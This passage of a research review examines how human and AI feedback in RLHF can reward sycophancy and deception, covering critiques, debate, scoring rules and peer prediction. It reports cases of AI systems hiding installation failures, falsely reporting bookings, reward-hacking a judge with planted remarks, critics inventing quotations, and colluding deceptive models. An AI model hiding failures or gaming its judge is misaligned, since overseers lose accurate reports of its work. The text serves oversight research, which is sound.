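If the second program is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). A rater who thinks these are equally likely rates the log −2. An admitted failure is rated −4, so hiding it raises the rating by 2 points but leaves the user 1 point worse off. If the installation works half the time, the honest method's average value and average rating are both 3.5. The method that hides errors has an average value of 3 but an average rating of 4.5, so RLHF will teach the assistant to hide errors.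 Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The same incentive was present in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, where a simulated assistant gave false reports about failed ticket bookings.

Making raters more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In this example, hiding errors earns the assistant a higher score unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Strong suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure will score that choice at −4.4, but the assistant can get −2.5 by openly attempting an installation that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the assistant gives up real value to make a better impression. They prove that, if the same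 events always look the same to the rater, any behaviour that looks best but isn't must involve at least one of these two faults.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. This correction found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, but in the fourth the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages are on, so no number of ratings could show how the rater valued each method. Showing raters more of what happened avoids this problem.

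The theory assumes that what raters see depends only on what happened, and it leaves out assistants that report on their own work. This limitation matters when raters are given evidence, because an assistant that picks its own sources also decides what the rater sees.

### Quotations help, but verdicts can mislead

Google DeepMind researchers tested a separate assistant for fact-checkers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three specially trained people had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as ground truth. The AI assistant worked in five steps:

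1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, which a program checked word for word against the search results.
4. Explain how the evidence bears on each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. Because the assistant alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online, the main comparison used the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower and it was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of its output or none of it. They rated about 14 sentences an hour.

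| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus explanations and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other published averages. With quotations alone, raters became more accurate when the AI verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations and verdicts helped them more when the AI was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help. Researchers call this deference to wrong verdicts *over-reliance*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer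 to the assistant, which would cancel the benefit of involving a person.

Raters over-relied on the help even though the screen warned them in several places that it could be misleading. A bonus worth an hour's wages for raters who got at least 80% right didn't reduce over-reliance either, although it did make unaided raters more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong.

All the raters could search the web, so the assistant had no private information. Search results alone barely helped (68.7%). The benefit seems to have come from picking out the relevant passages, which an unaided rater has to do in a few minutes.

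In a later round, however, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly. Quotations no longer gave raters a measurable advantage on the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate than raters without help. A developer who gives raters an assistant would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

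These accuracy figures combine two kinds of mistake, accepting a false sentence and rejecting a true one, so we can't tell from them how far the false approval rate fell. The raters were also checking single sentences, with no user whose belief an answer could endorse, and Jain and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. A quotation from a health service would probably help a rater who isn't sure whether antibiotics work on flu, but it might not persuade someone who firmly believes they do. Experiments on debate come closer to testing that second case.

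### One critique from an independent model

A critique points the rater directly to an error that sources would leave them to find. OpenAI tried critiques on summaries in 2022, in work led by William Saunders, and on program code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that these critiques helped people find flaws, but that the critics sometimes invented flaws. In the work on summaries, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

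Elasky and colleagues tested critiques on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong language model wrote an answer, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker language model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the answer argued for it, and there was no critic. The judge saw the full problem and answer in both conditions, so the critic could contribute skill but not information the judge lacked.

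In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic reduced the false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique to read. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one of these judges did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. This resembles the human fact-checkers' over-reliance. Because there were only five pairs and both problems occurred together, we can't tell how much each one mattered.

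Further rounds of argument added almost nothing after the first critique. In 94–99% of cases where critiques helped at all, judges who read one critique reached the same verdict as judges who read the full exchange. A single critique is therefore an efficient choice for labelling.

A fall of ten percentage points could decide which answer wins. In the earlier example of a gate, the false answer about antibiotics beat the correction by 3.0 to 2.7 because raters marked it correct 60% of the time. If critiques cut that to 50%, it would score 2.5 and the correction would win. In a weighted sum, the weight on correctness needed for the correction to win would fall from about 6.7 to 5. This assumes that people would respond to a critique of a popular belief as these judges responded to critiques of code, which nobody has tested.

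### Training a model against a critic

A judge that gives better verdicts on a fixed set of answers might not keep doing so once a model is trained against it, because training rewards answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Google DeepMind tested this on mathematics problems with known answers in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one model to play both solver and critic, with a weaker language model as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers used the known answers as a reward only in a separate run, which showed how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

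Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth about as closely as before, and the solver's accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with perfect feedback. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

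The researchers also had the judge compare two solutions instead of scoring one. The solver learned to exploit comparisons even faster than it learned to exploit single scores, because the judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness. Most preference data consists of such comparisons, but this result comes from one experiment with an AI judge.

The critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic regularly invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge's verdicts more accurate.

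In early runs, the critic also won almost every time by writing very long critiques. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think players will likely exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment from 2026 in which solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

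One fix is to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the known answers, but the critic improved only slowly. It easily learned to recognise correct solutions, so the hard part was convincing the judge. They suggest that the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

This is the most direct evidence here that helping the judge can protect the model being trained. It concerns mathematics, where errors are usually easier to demonstrate than in personal advice. The researchers expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive or sycophantic arguments on subjects with no agreed answer.

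### Two advisers or one?

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers to convince a judge. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer that is right half the time.

Early results on debate depended on whether the judge could see the same evidence as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. In the first, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate improved the judge's accuracy. In the second, led by Zachary Kenton, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

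Single advisers did badly in this early work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many human judges made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes 2024 experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

Two newer studies recorded what people believed beforehand, which makes them more relevant to the problem of agreeable falsehoods. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims about it. GPT-4o played the advisers and cited sources. The judge could ask questions over three rounds, and a session took about 11 minutes. Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about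 half the judges to start with a false belief about their topic. Each judge either read one debate of six short statements by Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser for three rounds.

| Topic and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Covid-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

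In both studies, debate improved accuracy but a single adviser didn't. The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the table suggests. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, which is too few to rule out chance as the reason the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ.

The Covid study also shows what happens when an adviser agrees with a mistaken judge, the same situation as when a false response agrees with a rater's mistaken belief. In 90 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the single adviser defended it. Only 18.9% of these judges ended with the right answer, compared with 74.7% when the adviser argued against the judge's wrong answer. Among judges who started with the right answer and faced an adviser arguing for the wrong one, just 49.3% ended with the right answer.

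Debate mostly protected people who were already right. We inferred this from the published figures for participants with mainstream views. In both debates and single-adviser sessions, about 42–43% of those who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Participants went from right to wrong in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions but only 8.6% of debates. So for a rater who already shares the user's misconception, debate was no better on average than an adviser who told the truth half the time, but much better than an adviser who agreed with the misconception.

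Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. Judges would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%.

Majority voting helps only when raters are right more often than wrong, so debate can also make it more useful. When Carro and colleagues combined real judges' answers by majority vote, accuracy was 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Having the judges discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

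Debate did not make raters more accurate in the DeepMind fact-checking study. One group saw two complete AI reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help, though the difference was not significant. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained their model to argue both sides, and that the two reports contained twice as much text as any other form of help. Raters may have ignored the reports. The reports also didn't respond to each other, and neither do the two answers in an ordinary preference comparison. A rater who sees one answer endorse a claim and the other correct it therefore gets both positions without any examination of where they conflict.

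Critics of the comparison call consultancy an unfair baseline because the adviser has to defend a falsehood half the time, which ordinary assistants don't do. Elasky and colleagues addressed this by letting the answering model defend its own answer, and a critic still helped in three of five pairs. In the programming tests, adding a second adviser without a critic did not close the gap. An adviser that defends falsehoods is less artificial for studying sycophancy, though, since a sycophantic assistant defends whatever the user believes.

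Results for people don't carry over to AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This makes the findings hard to combine, because the human studies measured only judging accuracy, while the study that trained a model used an AI judge.

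### Time, cost and what users like

Informed ratings are slow. At 11 minutes each, rating 40,000 comparisons, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, would take more than 7,300 hours. At the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed for their reading task, it would take 2,000 hours. Kenton and colleagues also needed more training steps to reach the best accuracy when training against a critic, partly because half of each batch went to the critic.

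A developer can save time by using a single critique or short quotations, and by sending people only the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave the remaining 280 sentences to raters with quotations, taking the majority verdict. The combined system judged 91.3% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help. They chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the system might do somewhat worse on new ones. Raters also never see the falsehoods that the AI confidently accepts, which could easily include popular misconceptions.

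A different objection is that informed raters no longer represent users. The person who asks about leftover antibiotics will read the answer without a critique or a set of quotations beside it. An answer that satisfies an informed rater may seem cold or pedantic to that person, and training a model only on informed verdicts would not discourage such answers. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, users rated the accuracy-first assistant the least satisfying of the four.

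The objection is sound if one rating has to measure both satisfaction and correctness. It is much weaker if the developer collects satisfaction ratings from people who have seen only the answer, and correctness ratings from people who have also seen the evidence. The second group ought to know more than the user, because a user who already had the facts wouldn't need correcting. One person could give both ratings by scoring satisfaction before opening the evidence. None of these experiments collected both ratings, so we don't know how much they would differ.

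Assistants could also narrow the difference by showing users the quotation that convinced the rater. Some users might accept a correction more readily when they can see where it comes from. But a model that is rewarded for convincing well-briefed raters may start to fill its answers with evidence users never wanted. This would resemble the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe. In another of their examples, an assistant learns to prove it has done the work by producing long installation logs that the user would rather not read.

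## Can feedback be scored by how well it predicts?

Evidence can help a rater reach an accurate view of an answer, but raters usually earn the same whether they report that view or just approve the kinder answer. A developer can instead treat each judgement as a prediction and pay raters for accuracy. This is fairly simple if someone will later establish the truth, for example through an expert check. Otherwise, the developer can only compare raters with one another, and a good score no longer depends directly on being right.

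### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

Suppose an expert is going to check an answer, and a rater first states the probability q that the expert will find it right. Let y be 1 if the expert does and 0 if not. Under the Brier score, which Turtel and colleagues used to grade forecasts, the rater's penalty is (q − y)². A rater who is privately 70% sure and says so expects a penalty of

$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.21.$$

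Claiming to be 100% sure costs nothing if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.30. For any private belief p, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The rater's report doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) defines this as the expected penalty being lowest only when forecasters report their true belief.

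Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, the same rater would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rater would do best to exaggerate.

The first term gives raters a reason to check claims. A rater who looks up the claim and becomes 95% sure, in either direction, expects a penalty of about 0.05 instead of 0.21. The developer can make this reduction large enough to justify the effort by multiplying all the penalties by the same positive number, which doesn't change which report is best.

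### Asking for a probability instead of a preference

To use this for preference data, a developer would replace "which answer is better?" with a question about each answer, such as "how likely is it that a pharmacist would find this advice correct?" Raters would still rate their satisfaction, but on a separate scale that doesn't affect their pay. A rater who knows that antibiotics don't cure flu could then give the kind answer full marks for satisfaction and a 10% chance of being correct. Raising that forecast to 60% out of sympathy would add 0.25 to the rater's expected penalty.

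The choice of target matters because raters who forecast how many users will click thumbs-up would give an honest, well-calibrated estimate of approval, which is the quantity the developer was trying to separate out.

Probabilities also record doubts that yes-or-no verdicts would hide, which helps when mistaken raters are unsure. In the earlier weighted sum, 60% of raters accepted the false answer, and the weight on correctness had to exceed about 6.7. Suppose those raters are only 65% sure of the false answer on average, the raters who reject it give it a 10% chance of being correct, and the correction's average forecast is 85%. The false answer's average forecast is then 43%, and the necessary weight falls to about 4.8. But if the raters who accept the false answer are 95% sure of it, its average forecast rises to 61%, and the weight has to exceed about 8.3.

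If experts check only a random 5% of answers and raters can't tell which, an honest forecast is still a rater's best one. But checking so few makes the incentive weak. With penalties in dollars, a rater who is 70% sure but reports 100% loses an average of 9 extra cents per checked answer, or less than half a cent per answer overall, so the developer would have to increase the penalties.

Pay must also follow the score closely. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) warn that honest reporting may no longer be a rater's best strategy when bonuses go only to those who pass a threshold. They studied schemes that compare raters with each other, and mention RLHF labels as a use, but the same problem arises here because a rater just short of the cutoff may do best to gamble on reporting 100%. One solution is to let the score set the chance of winning a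 fixed prize. If that chance is 1 minus the Brier penalty, a rater who is 70% confident wins 79% of the time by saying so and 70% by claiming certainty. The disadvantage is that luck decides more of each person's pay, which makes good raters harder to recognise.

Written feedback can be scored in a similar way. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) scored students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model extracted the main points from instructors' reviews, then recorded whether each student's review agreed with, disagreed with or didn't mention each point. A proper scoring rule compared these responses with the instructor's review of the same homework. The scores ranked reviews much as the instructor did, and tracked students' overall grades better than the instructor's own marks for the reviews did. Wu and Hartline suggest such rules might help prevent manipulation in RLHF,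 but didn't test this.

Raters can sincerely report false beliefs under any scoring rule. A rater who is 90% sure that antibiotics cure flu will report 90%, expecting a penalty of 0.09, but will receive one of 0.81. The penalty comes too late to correct that label, but the developer would learn from repeated penalties which raters to trust less. Nobody appears to have trained an assistant on forecasts collected this way, so their effect on the reward gap is unknown.

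### Predicting what another rater will say

Where no expert will ever check, it's tempting to pay raters for agreeing with each other. This discourages anyone who suspects that they hold a minority view. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed an alternative called *peer prediction*:

1. A rater reports a judgement.
2. The developer uses that report to calculate the probability of each judgement that another rater might give.
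3. The developer scores this forecast against the other rater's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

With a logarithmic rule, rater i, whose report is $r_i$, receives

$$\text{score}_i = \ln \Pr(r_j \mid r_i),$$

where $r_j$ is the other rater's report. The scores are never positive, so the developer adds a constant to make the pay worthwhile.

Miller and colleagues give an example about products whose numbers can also describe answers. Half of the answers are good and half are poor. A rater judges a good answer sound 85% of the time and a poor one sound 45% of the time, so raters call 65% of answers sound overall. If a rater thinks an answer is flawed, it is more likely to be poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will call it sound. A rater paid for agreement would therefore lie and report that the answer is sound.

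Under peer prediction, reporting "flawed" commits the rater to a forecast of 54% "sound" and 46% "flawed", which matches what the rater expects and scores −0.69 on average. Reporting "sound" would commit the rater to a forecast of 71% "sound" and 29% "flawed", which would score −0.75 on average. The honest report, "flawed", therefore scores higher, and the rater doesn't have to calculate anything.

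This works if everyone else is honest too. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. The developer also has to know the probabilities in the example, and raters have to accept them. For a new kind of question, a developer is unlikely to know how often raters approve a poor answer, because measuring that false approval rate requires ground truth.

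### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the developer to know these probabilities. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of other people will give each answer. An answer then scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{information score} = \ln \frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}.$$

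The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Raters also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters say the answer endorsing antibiotics for flu is correct, and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40 know it's wrong but realise the belief is popular, so they expect 70% of people to call it correct.

| Verdict | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Information score |
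|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 81% | −0.30 |
| Wrong | 40% | 16% | +0.95 |

The minority verdict scores higher because so few people expected it.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses the example of exaggerated tax deductions to explain why people expect honest answers to score best. Someone who exaggerates their deductions will usually think the practice is more common than a scrupulous person does, since each treats their own behaviour as a small piece of evidence about everyone else. The exaggerator therefore expects "yes, I have" to be more common than the group's average prediction. The scrupulous person expects the same of "no", so each expects to score best by answering honestly.

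The theory assumes that people start with the same beliefs, update them as a statistician would and belong to a very large group. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents fit this description, so they tested the method. In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. In some groups, the third of participants with the highest scores won a $25 bonus, while in the control group the bonuses were awarded at random. Those competing on scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones. The difference persisted when everyone was also paid ten cents for each item they claimed to recognise.

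The participants had heard that the method rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, which alone might have made them careful. In another experiment, though, people who were paid based on the scores without any explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. The method also did better than asking people to sign an oath.

This is good evidence that such payments can reduce bluffing. Raters who call an answer correct with no idea whether it is would be doing something similar. The experiments don't show that the payments correct sincerely held beliefs.

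### When everyone gives the same report

Honesty is never the only equilibrium in these schemes. If every other rater says "correct" to everything, a rater who reports "wrong" will usually lose money, even with good reason to report it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that in the original method, honesty typically isn't even the equilibrium that pays raters the most.

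In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran an online experiment with nearly 2,000 players to test which equilibrium people choose. Players imagined collecting Halloween sweets at one of two kinds of house. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one kind and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which type it was. The clown couldn't check, and paid each player by comparing their report with that of one other randomly chosen player or, in four-player games, with those of all three others. The same players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds and could see what the others had reported.

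Under one payment table, a player earned 1.50 a round when everyone said "M&M's" and 0.91 on average when everyone told the truth. The share of games in which all the players always said "M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46%. When everyone saying "M&M's" paid the same as everyone saying "gummy bears", players settled on "gummy bears", the slightly more common sweet, in 36% of games. Under either table, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone telling the truth.

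The researchers then made it unprofitable for all players to give the same report. In one version, identical reports paid 0.15 a round, compared with 0.50 for honesty. Players mostly avoided the shared reports, but they did not settle on truthful reporting in any game. When players received a flat 0.90 whatever they said, two-thirds were truthful in every round.

That comparison may somewhat understate how well peer prediction would work in a labelling job. Players on flat pay played alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with, and telling the truth took no effort. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either sweet, and did not encourage them to be honest. Kong and colleagues point out that a real surveyor would encourage honesty. Raters who work separately and never see each other's labels would find it harder to settle on a shared report, though contractors in the same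 office might manage it.

The theoretical reply is to design payments under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible for questions with two answers, by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the method. Another design, *correlated agreement*, compares raters over many questions. A simplified version of its score, for questions with two answers, is

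$$\Pr(\text{agree on the same question}) - \Pr(\text{agree on different questions}).$$

Two raters who call everything correct agree on 100% of both shared and unrelated answers, so they score zero. In the example from Miller and colleagues, honest raters would agree on 62.5% of shared answers and 54.5% of unrelated ones, for a score of 0.08.

Raters can score well under this scheme by agreeing on something other than quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that anyone grading an essay can see its length and layout at a glance. If raters call the longer half of the answers correct and the rest wrong, they agree on every shared answer and on half of the unrelated ones, which gives them a score of 0.5, about six times what honest raters would get. The paper proves that when careful reading takes effort, any scheme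 that uses only raters' reports and doesn't know in advance how honest reports are distributed will have some situation in which every rater would be better off using a shortcut.

Raters can see whether an answer agrees with the user as easily as they can see its length. Raters who mark such agreement as correct would predict one another's ratings very well, even without coordinating.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend dropping the comparison between raters. The developer pays a flat amount for most answers, checks a few against a trusted evaluator and pays for accuracy on those. If careful work costs a rater c in effort, the necessary share of checks p satisfies

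$$p \times (\text{average reward for care} - \text{average reward for the shortcut}) = c.$$

For example, suppose careful work costs a rater the equivalent of 10 cents. If a checked answer earns 80 cents for careful work and 30 cents for the shortcut, the developer must check 20% of answers. Multiplying both rewards by ten reduces this to 2%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for nearly all the peer prediction schemes they knew of, adding comparisons between raters can't reduce the number of checks further and may increase it. A rater who abandons a shortcut that everyone else uses loses the payment for matching them, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well. The result assumes that the checks are unbiased and that the developer cares about the number of checks, not the total paid to raters. The researchers also report that flat pay with checks worked well over three years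 in a large class whose students graded each other.

### Scoring a model's answers without an answer key

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Their method scores models' answers and uses no human raters. An answer earns a high score if reading it helps a separate model, the scorer, to predict another model's answer to the same question:

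$$\text{score}(A) = \log \Pr(B \mid A) - \log \Pr(B).$$

Here A is the answer under evaluation and B is the other model's answer. The researchers give the scorer a few earlier questions with both models' answers, then a new question. They measure the probability it assigns to the exact text of B, with and without A included. If including A raises that probability from 2% to 5%, A scores log(5/2), or about 0.92. If A misleads the scorer and lowers the probability from 2% to 1%, A scores about −0.69. Real answers were hundreds of words long, so the actual probabilities are far smaller, but the score is calculated the same way.

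The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers removed the answer keys and used them only to measure accuracy afterwards. Four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions, one of which was instructed to deceive. The scorer had 0.135 billion parameters.

To test whether the scores could restore truthfulness, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it next on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a language model judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

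In separate tests, the method was better at detecting deceptive answers when the scorer was much weaker than the models it scored. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the scorer's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness and will predict badly if the witness lies, while the witness makes little difference to a capable juror who can work out the case alone.

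They also tested the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF for their reading task and found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the method only detects models instructed to lie.

Detecting deception is easier than recognising a correct answer. The researchers measured how closely each method's scores tracked whether individual answers were right:

| Parameters of the scorer or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, language model as judge |
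|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong result tend to be low, so comparing the methods is more informative than looking at the absolute values. With the two largest scorers, peer prediction slightly favoured wrong answers. A developer would have to choose the scorer carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing it using a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

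Collusion is the other weakness. The paper's guarantee covers a single model that starts to deceive while the others stay honest. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones as soon as half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller scorer sometimes still gave higher scores to the honest minority. The researchers checked that the method wasn't simply rewarding similarity to a majority by using different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. They regard protection against collusion as an open problem.

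### A misconception that everyone shares

Peer prediction can reward a falsehood even if nobody lies or colludes. If raters share a flattering misconception, each one's mistake predicts the others' very well.

Suppose the four raters and the pharmacist from the earlier discussion of weighting judge a set of answers, half of which endorse popular misconceptions and half of which correct them. The four raters accept every endorsement and reject every correction, so any two of them score 0.5 under correlated agreement. The pharmacist does the opposite, never agreeing with the others on the same answer but agreeing on half of the unrelated ones, and scores −0.5. A rater who tossed a coin would average zero. The pharmacist could score 0.5 by pretending to share the misconceptions, so the scheme would reward its best-informed rater for lying even though it is meant to encourage honesty.

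Peer prediction's guarantee fails here because it assumes that raters share a starting belief about how judgements are distributed, and that holding a view makes each of them expect others to hold it too. The pharmacist's view doesn't create that expectation. Qiu and colleagues relax the assumption of identical starting beliefs and prove that if participants and scorers are independent draws from one population, honesty is approximately the best strategy once there are enough of both, because a lie tailored to one scorer's beliefs is unlikely to work on the rest. But honesty in this theorem means reporting the answer one believes, so a large sample from a population that believes antibiotics treat flu will honestly report that belief.

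Their results by subject are consistent with this worry. Average peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in physics (0.75) and mathematics (0.80), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that participants' starting beliefs differ more outside science. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, although nobody has separated the two explanations.

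The Bayesian truth serum handles this problem better, because an informed minority can win under it. In the flu example, the 40 raters who knew the truth scored 0.95 and the 60 who didn't scored −0.30. The informed raters won because they expected to be outnumbered, while the mistaken ones thought nearly everyone agreed with them. If the mistaken raters instead expected only 60% of people to call the answer correct, and the informed raters expected only 40% to do so, the false verdict would be more common than predicted and score +0.16, while the true one would score −0.16. If nobody in the group knows the truth, there is no informed minority to reward.

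Comparing raters with one another can still be useful when their mistakes differ. Wang, Liu and Chen used peer scores to find the better forecasters in 14 sets of human predictions, without looking at the outcomes. Averaging only the top scorers' forecasts was more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. Those four methods, including one that relied on answers being more common than predicted, each did well on some datasets but not consistently.

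For agreeable falsehoods, the truth serum's second question may be most useful for choosing which answers experts should check. A developer could ask raters for their own verdict and a prediction of other people's verdicts, then send experts the answers that far more raters called wrong than the group had predicted. In the flu example, 40% of raters called the answer wrong, while the typical prediction was about 16%. The answers sent to experts would probably include some popular misconceptions that a majority vote had approved, and the experts would decide which answers were false.

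## Can the reward for agreement be removed after the labels are collected?

A developer may already have hundreds of thousands of ordinary preference labels and no budget for better ones. The developer can instead keep the labels and correct the reward, either by subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with the user or by building the reward from separate parts. These corrections can reduce agreement, but it is much harder to reduce only unwarranted agreement.

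### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty from the formula for how training multiplies the odds of endorsement. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's claim and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts with a false claim, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

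where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average weights of the endorsing and correcting answers. On all other prompts, the reward stays as it was.

In the flu example, raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.41, so the penalty is also 0.41. After training with the penalty, the model still endorses antibiotics 20% of the time, as it did at the start. Without the penalty, it would endorse them 56% of the time. If raters prefer the correction, the penalty is zero and training still makes endorsement rarer.

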